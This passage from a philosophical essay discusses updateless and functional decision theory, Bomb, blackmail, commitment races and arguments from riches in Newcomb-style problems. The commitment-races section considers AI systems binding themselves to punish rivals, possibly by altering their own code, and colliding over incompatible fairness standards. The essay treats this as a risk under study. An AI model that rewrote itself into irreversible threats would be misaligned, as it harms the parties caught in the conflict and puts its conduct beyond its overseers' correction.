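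Choosing in advance causes trouble when the prior leaves out a possibility. If the agent never considered that the coin might be weighted, its policy has no instruction for that discovery, so it pays. An ordinary Bayesian agent can't raise a credence from zero by conditionalising either, but here it doesn't need to, because it refuses to pay once it sees tails.

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent "closed-minded" if it keeps to its plan after thinking of a possibility it had missed. Their "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this revised prior favours. If it discovers that coins can be weighted, it refuses to pay on this coin but would still pay on a fair one. Conditionalisation, by contrast, only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent has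 already listed. The paper leaves open how the agent should choose its revised prior.

Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* for revising the prior, using a repeated mugging in which Omega keeps asking for money over the same coin toss. If the stakes are the same each time, a prior of ½ favours paying on every visit, and after 50 visits the agent has paid $5,000 over a coin it has known all along landed tails. Most people would want to stop at some point. But it is harder to say what the agent would be correcting by revising its prior, because ½ was the chance of heads before the toss.

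### Which facts should the agent ignore?

A partially updateless agent updates on some facts, which it treats as settled, and ranks its policies by how well they do across the possibilities it still regards as open. For example, an agent could update on everything it has learned up to today and on nothing it learns afterwards. It would refuse to pay Omega if it already knew yesterday's toss had landed tails, but would pay after losing a toss tomorrow.

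Deciding which facts to settle first is difficult, particularly in mathematics. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails and even as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has a credence of ½ that it is even, so the policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950. An agent that has calculated it and found it odd values the same policy at −$100. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how much mathematics it had done when it fixed its prior. It can't fix its prior before doing any, because it needs mathematics to compare policies.

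Some researchers who have tried to combine learning with commitment think this trade-off is unavoidable. Working out more before it commits helps an agent handle ordinary problems better, but reduces the number of bargains it can make with versions of itself for whom the facts would have been different.

Defenders of UDT reply that the agent never needs to stay ignorant. It can calculate the digit, use it to win a quiz and still pay Omega, because it could have picked a policy of doing both beforehand. This works if the agent foresaw both the quiz and Omega. In a situation it hadn't foreseen, it has to decide whether its response should depend on the digit. It can't use what it now knows to make that decision without updating, and if it relies on its old prior instead, the decision is only as good as that prior.

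One compromise is for the agent to update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. It would pay Omega after losing a coin toss but not after calculating that the digit was odd. Thinking harder can then never make its policy worse, and the agent seems to give up little, since few people expect to bet on digits of π. However, the distinction isn't always clear, because an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's display learns a mathematical fact by observation.

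### The bomb in the left-hand box

A policy can also look bad when its prior is accurate. In a case that MacAskill calls Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast which box it would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she forecast that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either box. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she forecast "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never deal with another predictor.

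FDT tells the agent to take the box with the bomb. An agent that would do this will almost certainly find no bomb, and so saves $100. If avoiding the death is worth D dollars, the two policies have these expected losses:

- take the left-hand box even on seeing the bomb: D × 10⁻²⁴
- take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb: $100

The first is smaller unless D is more than 10²⁶, which is a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

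MacAskill thinks this recommendation refutes the theory. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome must choose the act with the best one. The agent here can see the bomb and knows what it will do, so by this principle the agent should pay the $100.

Demski replied that taking the left-hand box is optimal by the probabilities in MacAskill's own setup. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and should judge those agents by how they do across everything that could have happened. If 10²⁴ agents would take the left-hand box, about one of them burns to death and each of the others saves $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends the choice, arguing that the predictor's forecast and the agent's act depend on the same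 decision procedure. That explains why such agents rarely find a bomb, but the agent in this problem has already found one.

Another commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the problem is ambiguous because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take the left-hand box whatever its policy for bombs, so the predictor will forecast "left". If the real agent then finds a bomb, the predictor must have made one of her rare mistakes, and under UDT the agent should pay the $100. The disagreement arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. In that case, an agent that sees a bomb can't be sure it is the real one. An agent that cares only about itself, even when it is the simulation, may prefer the right-hand box, but UDT ranks policies by how the real agent fares.

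Guaranteed Payoffs is an attractive principle, but it also implies that the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she reaches the cash machine, unless she cares about keeping her word. Anyone who thinks she should pay because it was the better policy has rejected the principle. The sums above already include the harm of burning to death, so it would be inconsistent to accept the policy argument for the hitchhiker and reject it for Bomb merely because the loss is larger.

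Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in a less exotic case. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average, while an agent that pays always gets the blackmail letter and loses $1,000. FDT tells the agent to refuse, even after it has received the letter. The margin is narrow, so the agent needs an accurate estimate of her error rate. If the true rate is 0.002, refusing costs $2,000 on average. Schwarz, who considers a demand for only $1, says the agent would be insane not to pay, but admits he can't prove this from neutral premises.

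MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, much as Parfit did with the islander. A disposition to refuse blackmail can then be the best one to have, even if refusing is the wrong act once the letter has come. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) lets defenders of FDT concede part of this point by treating sticking to the policy as a way of cooperating with one's past self, not as a claim about which act is best. But it keeps FDT's recommendations, so the agent in Bomb still takes the left-hand box.

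### A policy that makes its followers miserable

Almost everyone who follows the policy in Bomb benefits from it, but in Procreation, a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, everyone who follows FDT's policy ends up worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, though he would still much rather exist than not. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them.

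For example, suppose a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with children 40, and never being born 0. Suppose also that if following FDT meant not having children, the man's father would still have had him with a probability of 0.2, perhaps by accident. A policy of having children is then worth 40, and a policy of not having them is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. But every man who faces this choice already exists, so those who follow FDT get 40 and those who follow CDT get 100.

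A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is impossible. If each father had children only because he followed FDT, the same must be true of his own father, and so on back, so the line could have no first father. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice only to make the son's existence more likely, not certain, and that this involves no contradiction. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

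That seems right if the average covers only people who exist. FDT does better only if the average also includes people who were never born, each counted as 0. A UDT agent may avoid the problem, depending on its prior. If it ranks policies by its first credences, it already existed when it had them, so its policy can't put its existence at risk and it remains childless. If it instead uses the credences it ought to have without any evidence, even of its own existence, its calculation is the same as the FDT agent's.

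### Supposing the impossible

FDT requires the agent to imagine its decision procedure giving an output that it can't give. Schwarz says we have no good models for reasoning from such impossible suppositions, and explains why good models would be hard to find.

When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows from it, including a contradiction. But everything follows from a contradiction, so by that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

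To avoid this, the agent would have to stop drawing some conclusions that its assumptions imply. It has to remain certain of basic arithmetic while it imagines the different output, or it couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic implies that the procedure does not give that output. The agent would then be certain of some claims without being certain of what they entail, which breaks the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to show that FDT is a form of expected utility theory, and that theorem assumes that suppositions respect those laws.

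Schwarz also asks how much else should change when an agent imagines FDT giving a different answer in Newcomb's problem. If FDT's answers to other problems may change too, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to define what would follow from such a supposition. Their formula takes as input a graph of what depends on the procedure's output, much as CDT needs a graph of what causes what. The comparison is reasonable, but there are established methods for working out causes from experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent for these other dependencies. Until someone finds one, FDT's recommendations will depend largely on the choices of whoever draws the graph.

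MacAskill gives examples where it is unclear how to draw the line between modelling an agent's reasoning and merely correlating with the agent's choice. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and a predictor bases her forecast on nationality. She isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT apparently recommends two-boxing, although the case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how she makes her forecasts. He also imagines a physical process like the smoking lesion that gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could change which choice is right.

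He doubts that there is even a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators perform different calculations, but if its meaning is reversed, they perform the same calculation and write the answer differently. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is correct.

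A simpler supposition might avoid some of these difficulties. Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here", which is an ordinary possibility, since such agents exist. Demski similarly points out that in problems with one decision-maker and ordinary chances, an agent using UDT can compare policies without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. Impossible suppositions become hard to avoid when the agent knows its own program well enough to prove what it will do, and Demski thinks EDT has problems in that case too.

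### Does the agent believe it controls the past?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that FDT works only because its followers are deluded. An FDT agent acts as though it could control mathematical functions and events long past. If it believed that it could, its success would be another case of a useful false belief, like that of the one-boxer with the causal mistake.

They answer that the agent holds no such belief. It would deny that any signal travels back to the predictor, and it doesn't believe in the other outputs it imagines. They add that a CDT agent in a deterministic world does much the same, because it imagines taking various acts when only one is physically possible.

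A side bet supports the first part of this answer, as it did with Omega. Suppose an FDT agent has received the blackmail letter and intends to refuse. A bystander, whom the blackmailer did not take into account, offers the agent an even-money bet that pays if the information comes out. The agent accepts and wins. Someone who really believed that refusing would undo the blackmail would turn the bet down.

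The comparison with CDT is less convincing. When a CDT agent imagines taking the other box, it imagines something that the past and the laws of nature happen to rule out. An FDT agent has to imagine something that logic rules out, which Schwarz points out the main versions of CDT never require. So FDT needs a method of comparison that nobody has fully explained, although it does not depend on a false belief about control.

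### Racing to commit

So far, one agent has chosen a policy and a predictor has responded to it. When several agents choose policies in advance, each may want the others to respond to its own. This can go wrong, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10.

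The first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees her do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, points out that this gives both drivers a reason to commit as early as possible. If each is 95% confident that the other will see the commitment and swerve, each seems to lose only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average by going straight, compared with 1 by swerving. So both throw out their steering wheels, and each loses 10. The two firms that each committed to 6 units made the same mistake.

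The outcome depends on how much each agent has learned about the other, rather than on which acts first in time. A driver who works out that her rival is going straight will want to swerve, and a rival who foresees this will go straight. Thinking carefully about her rival can therefore weaken her position, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. The agent protects itself against anyone who would exploit what it might learn later, but it commits when it knows least.

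Even agents that want only to be treated fairly can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much, but use different standards of fairness from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the systems are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most each could have used. If the first system insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, their demands add up to $116.67. Each then judges that the other is demanding too much, which both have committed to punish.

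Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the danger. He considers the problem more serious for AI systems than for people, since a program may be able to bind itself simply by altering its own code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He presents this as a possible danger and says he isn't certain it is a big one.

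### Can the agents avoid a collision?

Open-minded updatelessness deals with part of the problem. Macé and colleagues apply it to a version of Chicken in which a driver, Alice, faces a predictor who foresees her policy, moves first and lets her see the move. If her policy is to go straight whatever happens, an ordinary predictor swerves. But some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight regardless. If p is the chance that her predictor is crazy, always going straight loses 10p on average and giving way to anyone who goes straight loses 1, so she should give way if p is above 1/10.

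Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy, and then she sees one go straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going and crashes. If she is open-minded, she revises her prior and swerves if her new p is above 1/10. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this too. It goes straight to make her consider that it might be crazy, and she swerves, even though it would have swerved if it had predicted that she would keep going.

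Macé and his co-authors show that no policy can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal one, even though others can sometimes exploit it. This seems the better choice for Alice, since losing 1 to a bluff is much less bad than losing 10 to a driver she failed to imagine. But it doesn't end the race, because rivals now have a reason to behave strangely to make her revise her prior in their favour.

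Agents could also make their commitments depend on one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026), gives the example of an AI system that will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other system has committed to the same strategy. This works well when both sides agree on what counts as cooperation, but it doesn't help the two systems dividing $100, because they disagree about that.

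The centre, which studies conflict between AI systems, is also working on what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents settle a conflict that leave nobody worse off, however the conflict would otherwise have gone. For example, two drivers might arrange for any crash to be a minor bump in which each loses 2 instead of 10. But a milder crash makes it more tempting to go straight, which would now be worthwhile up to a 50% chance of a crash, instead of 10%. The arrangement is safe only if both drivers keep choosing as though they would still lose 10 in a crash.

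*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands, such as the $16.67 above, from turning into a disaster.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem by itself. It helps with tasks that don't get harder as the agent improves, such as beating a particular person at Go. But an agent playing against a copy of itself gains nothing from becoming smarter, because its opponent improves as fast as it does. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but they may also find better ways to take a larger share, and it isn't clear which will matter more.

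## What makes a comparison fair

Much of the argument over choosing policies in advance concerns which agents end up with more money. Such comparisons mean little unless the agents had the same opportunities and the problems are a reasonable test. Decision theorists have debated both conditions since the 1970s.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers tend to be richer than two-boxers, and they have long used this as an argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave in 2012:

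1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Causalists accept that one-boxers do better on average, but deny that this makes their choice rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against assuming that a rational agent picks the act with the highest average return. That return is the expected utility conditional on the act, so this amounts to assuming EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers end up richer because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

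Another causalist explanation, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, is that the predictor offers the million mainly to people she expects to choose irrationally. Lewis added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "there were no millions to be had" by the time they chose.

Wells illustrates the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but the day before, an observer looks at each player and puts in the million if she judges that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box nearly always gets $1,000,000, and a green-eyed player who takes both nearly always gets $1,000. The blue-eyed player ends up richer despite leaving $1,000 behind, while the green-eyed player gets all the money that was available.

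Yudkowsky answers that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the agent's choice, not to how the agent reaches it. Someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the million just as an EDT agent does. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that the predictor isn't rewarding irrationality as such, and says that a problem in which the predictor did so would be very different. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making the weaker claim that the predictor rewards a predicted act that happens to be irrational.

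The causalist needs only the weaker claim, which still means that one-boxers usually have more money in front of them. But eye colour is a poor comparison in one respect. Taking one box gives a green-eyed player no evidence that her eyes are blue, and Wells notes that under EDT, anyone who knows their own eye colour should take both boxes in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. So Bluecomb shows that richer people haven't always chosen better, which one-boxers can accept, but it doesn't show that the inference fails in Newcomb's problem.

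Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get more. In the thought experiments called Frankfurt cases, a device in someone's brain would force her to make a certain choice if she showed any sign of choosing otherwise, but she makes the choice unprompted and the device never acts. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that she still had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't use the claim about opportunity to defend two-boxing. The argument doesn't work against a causalist who rejects the usual view of Frankfurt cases.

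### Deadlock

Both sides could agree that judging two choices by their results requires comparing agents whose circumstances differ only in what they choose and in whatever their choices make a difference to. This explains why Bluecomb is unfair, since nobody's choice makes a difference to their eye color.

They would still disagree about what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the comparison must hold the contents of the opaque box constant, and two-boxers get $1,000 more. If it means "be evidence for", the contents may vary with the choice, and one-boxers get $979,000 more. So the argument from riches refutes CDT only for someone who already rejects a causal account of making a difference. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who opposed CDT, called it a stalemate.

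Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a different problem. A perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to take. The amounts below are illustrative.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take crate A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

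Crate B never pays less than crate A and sometimes pays more, so a CDT agent can be sure that it won't take A. The predictor will have foreseen this. Once the case where the predictor expects A is ruled out, C never pays less than B and sometimes pays more, so the agent takes C and gets nothing, while people who take A get a million.

In Newcomb's problem, causalists can say that two-boxers do better than one-boxers would have done with the same boxes. They can't say the same about taking crate C here, because a person facing three empty crates gets nothing whichever she takes. Hare and Hedden think this strengthens the case against CDT. But C only tied with the other crates, so the agents who took it still did as well as they could have by the causal standard. As before, one can count their poverty against them only after rejecting that standard.

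### A fair coin and a light

Wells thinks the causalist reply is right about Newcomb's problem, but that an argument from riches can still succeed where everyone has the same opportunities. In his first example, a distributor tosses a fair coin, then puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it free gains $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000 on average, a difference due only to the agent's choice.

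He then adds a predictor who is 99% accurate. She knows what is in the box, forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and sets a light:

| | The box holds the cheque | The box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| She forecast that the agent would take it free | Light on | A coin toss decides |
| She forecast that the agent would pay | A coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing. If it would rather choose without looking, it has to pay a fee of $2,000.

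An EDT agent that looks at the light pays $3,000 whether it is on or off. If the light is on and the predictor forecast that the agent would pay, the box must hold the cheque. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT values it at about $2,900, compared with $2,700 for taking the box free. If the light is off and the predictor forecast that the agent would take the box free, the box must hold the invoice. Taking it free is therefore bad news, and EDT values that at about −$3,900, compared with −$3,700 for paying.

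An EDT agent can foresee this, so it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking. It then takes the box free and loses $1,000 a round on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 a round on average. The coin settled what was in the box before the predictor arrived, so both agents find the cheque equally often. Wells says he sees no way out of the argument and gives up EDT.

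An EDT agent could avoid the loss by binding itself in advance to look and then take the box free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, so this inability can't explain why EDT agents are poorer. But Wells's argument doesn't favour CDT over every rival. A UDT agent's best policy is to take the box free whatever the light shows, so it doesn't pay the fee and also gains $1,000.

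Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed identifies four decision problems that could fit Wells's story, and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer.

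Wells's own figures show how the result can depend on which agents one compares. Suppose some agents look at the light and always pay, while others look and always take the box free. Their average results are:

| | When the light is on | When the light is off | Over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $2,902 | −$3,678 | −$2,000 |
| Always takes it free | $2,678 | −$3,902 | $1,000 |

Payers are $224 better off than other agents who see the same light, but $3,000 worse off over all rounds. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because payers see the light on in only about a quarter of rounds, while the others see it on in about three-quarters. Payers therefore seem to choose well if we compare only agents with the same evidence, but badly if we judge by the whole game.

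According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the agents' situations differ even before they look. An EDT agent knows that it will pay for the box if it looks, and a CDT agent knows that it won't. A CDT agent that expected to become an EDT agent after looking would pay the fee too. Weatherson replies that the agents' situations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent believes it faces an empty box and an EDT agent believes it faces a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT was unfair as well. This reply is strong because Ahmed relies on that argument.

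### Wealth held and wealth created

A causalist who calls a comparison unfair should be able to say which comparison would be fair. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries out four answers in an imaginary conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. They have just played Newcomb's problem on a game show, with a predictor who was right 90% of the time.

Chloe first suggests that a choice is irrational if another would have paid more in the same series of rounds. A one-boxer finds the million nine times in ten and averages $900,000, but she would have averaged $901,000 by taking both boxes. Erica reminds Chloe of a game with two doors. The predictor puts $100 behind whichever door she expects the player not to open, and is right 80% of the time. Players average $20 with either door, and would have averaged $80 with the other. By Chloe's test, both choices are irrational,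 which she would rather not accept.

She then tries judging strategies that choose at random. Opening each door half the time seems to be worth $50, but the player still averages only $20 because this predictor can foresee random choices, as Death could foresee the coin toss.

Chloe next suggests ignoring the predictor's skill when working out what a strategy is worth. Erica answers with a game in which envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Under her rule, Chloe would take X seven times in eight, because the two envelopes then look equally good. She would average $11.25, while always taking Y would earn $20. Chloe gives up the idea, since she knows the predictor can foresee what she will do.

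Her final proposal is to compare how much money each choice wastes, meaning how much more the other choice would have earned over the same rounds.

| | Average winnings | Winnings from the other choice | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Open either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Take envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
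| Take envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe would choose whichever option wastes less. She takes both boxes, opens either door and picks envelope X. She compares one-boxers to a rich heir, whose fortune doesn't prove that he invests wisely because he inherited most of it. To judge his investing, we need to know what his fortune would have been if he had invested differently.

This standard is consistent, but it has two drawbacks. Accepting it means conceding that rational players can predictably end up poorer, since Chloe averages $10 with envelope X and could have had $20 with Y. It also measures waste by what the other choice would have caused. Erica thinks leaving the thousand behind entitles her to credit for the million, because it is evidence that the million is there. She can reject Chloe's standard for the same reason Chloe rejects hers, so neither persuades the other.

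A causal theory of this kind can sometimes beat EDT on average winnings too. In a game Weatherson devised, an agent sees how a fair coin landed and then says "up" or "down". A demon who has foreseen the agent's strategy hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. If the agent would say the same word either way, the demon has to guess at random.

| | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
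|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, agent says "down" | 44 | 0 |

Any sensible agent says "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says "down" because it expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which would give it 44. It therefore gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. An agent that follows Gallow's causal theory also says "up" after tails, so the demon learns nothing and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127.

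If the 400 were 50, the causal agent would average 39.5 and the EDT agent would be ahead. Yet neither agent considers that number when deciding what to say after tails, the only choice on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use arguments from riches, because which theory these arguments favour depends on the problem. He leaves open whether people who judge whole policies can use them. A UDT agent would take the number into account, saying "up" both times when it is 400 and switching to "down" after tails when it is 50.

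### Testing theories like medicines

Greene wants to judge decision theories by their results, as a pharmacologist judges a drug. He calls a theory "success-first" if it is justified by how well its followers do. Schelling partly inspired this approach. Suppose two people in separate rooms will each win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". The usual game-theoretic advice to pick at random works half the time. Most people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling thought a rule that works this well is rational, even if no one can derive it from axioms.

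An experiment varies one thing and holds constant whatever that thing doesn't affect. In Greene's view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. If an experimenter varies the act, the contents of the boxes stay the same, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If she varies the agent's decision theory, the predictor responds to the change, and agents whose theories recommend taking one box earn far more. The results are the same when both boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so smoking does better in both experiments.

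Greene favours varying the theory, because he finds it odd to think of an agent's rationality as a handicap. But a causalist could find it just as odd to call an act rational when it predictably leaves the agent $1,000 worse off than the alternative would. The right trial for a drug depends on what the doctor wants to know, so the comparison with medicine doesn't settle which experiment to run.

His approach does give a way to test theories that aim at success. For example, he argues that Meacham's rule fails whichever way one calculates expected utility. If Meacham's agent ranks its policies evidentially, it refuses to smoke in the lesion problem. If it ranks them causally, it should one-box only if the forecast is still to come, which it has to judge by its initial credences. It may have formed these without any evidence of the date, and if they make a future forecast unlikely enough, it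 takes both boxes. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty because it doesn't depend on time.

Under Greene's approach, a UDT agent gets no credit for one-boxing when the forecast came from its DNA, even though such agents usually get the million. The agent's decision theory can't have caused such a forecast, so in his view the experiment would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

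### What the payoff depends on

Greene sets three conditions for a proper test of an ideal agent. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, it must have unlimited capacity to think, and its reward must not depend on which decision theory it uses. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar idea of a fair problem, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

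Such conditions matter because different agents do best in different kinds of problem.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Who does best on average |
|---|---|---|
| The act and facts unrelated to it | Betting on a horse after a weather report | CDT, EDT and UDT agents alike |
| A forecast of the act | Newcomb's problem | EDT, FDT and UDT agents |
| The whole policy, including acts in situations that may never arise | Two transparent boxes, or Omega's coin toss | FDT and UDT agents |
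| What the agent believes | Asking Laila on a date | Agents with the belief that pays, true or false |
| Which procedure the agent uses | A dinner for decision theorists | Whoever the host prefers |

In a blog post on Ahmed's version of the argument from riches, Schwarz imagines a dinner where the host offers known followers of CDT a five-star menu and known followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the CDT followers' better meals as evidence for CDT. Schwarz says that the winnings of two groups are relevant only if both face the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice.

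Schwarz, a two-boxer, would compare agents only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the boxes. Two-boxers then win by $1,000 whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. Ahmed compares agents who have the same information when they choose. One-boxers then win by $979,000 if one box is opaque, but two-boxers win by $1,000 if both are transparent. FDT's defenders treat seeing a full box and seeing an empty one as parts of a single problem. On that view, agents who would leave the $1,000 when they see the million win the transparent version by $979,010.

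So each side groups the agents in a way that makes its own theory win. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own grouping without assuming what he wants to prove, and he thinks the others can't either. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

FDT's defenders have a reason for allowing payoffs to depend on an agent's whole policy but not on its decision procedure. In the transparent version, any agent can get the money by behaving the right way, whatever its reasons, whereas an EDT agent can't get a decent dinner however it behaves. This difference makes their position less arbitrary than it looks. But a causalist will say that someone who sees an empty box can't get the million by behaving differently either, because the behaviour that would have earned it belongs to a situation she isn't in.

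### A problem for every procedure

Even under a careful definition of fairness, no procedure wins on every problem. If a procedure P always picks a definite option, a designer can build a problem with two buttons, work out which one P would press, and put $1,000 behind the other. An agent that uses P gets nothing, while an agent that always presses the other button gets $1,000, even if it has never thought about the problem. If P chooses at random, the designer can put the money behind the button that P is less likely to press, so an agent that uses P earns at most $500 on average.

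Arguments of this kind are called diagonal arguments, after the method Georg Cantor used to show that any list of infinite decimals must leave some out. This one applies to every procedure whose choices the designer can work out, including FDT and UDT.

Problems that single out one procedure are hard to exclude as unfair, because once the money is in place, the payoff depends only on which button the agent presses, and everyone faces the same two buttons. The difficulty is clearer in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simulates an FDT agent facing that same problem. If the simulated agent takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in every player's opaque box, whatever theory the player uses.

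An FDT agent reasons that the simulation will choose as it does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it took both, it would get $1,000. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Defenders of FDT can complain that the problem targets their theory. Causalists can answer that every agent faces the same boxes here, unlike in the standard Newcomb problem. Greene's condition doesn't clearly exclude the problem, because the CDT agent's reward depends on a theory that it doesn't use.

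The diagonal argument rules out defending a theory by saying that it always wins. It doesn't show that all procedures are equally good, since a chess program can lose to an opponent designed to beat it and still be far stronger than most others. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test. If he's right, anyone defending a theory has to say which problems count and how much weight each one gets.

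### A prize for believing that 2 + 2 = 5

Suppose a rich mind reader gives $1,000 to anyone who sincerely believes that 2 + 2 = 5. A truth-seeking agent gets nothing, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't help it unless some act would change its beliefs. If a pill could produce the belief, the agent might sensibly take it, much as Parfit's householder took his drug, but afterwards it would no longer be truth-seeking.

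Greene's accuracy condition excludes this prize, because nobody can win it if every agent in the test has accurate beliefs. The prize doesn't favour a particular decision theory, since a CDT agent and an EDT agent with the same belief would both collect it. Under these conditions, truth-seeking agents never lose to agents with false beliefs, but only because the rules exclude anyone with false beliefs.

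Greene has a good reason to require accurate beliefs. A flu drug trial shouldn't count it as a failure when the drug doesn't help people who wrongly think they have flu. If the aim is to find out how an agent should choose given what it believes, its mistakes about the facts would confuse the result. But the winnings in such a test aren't evidence that accurate beliefs help an agent do better, since the test assumes them.

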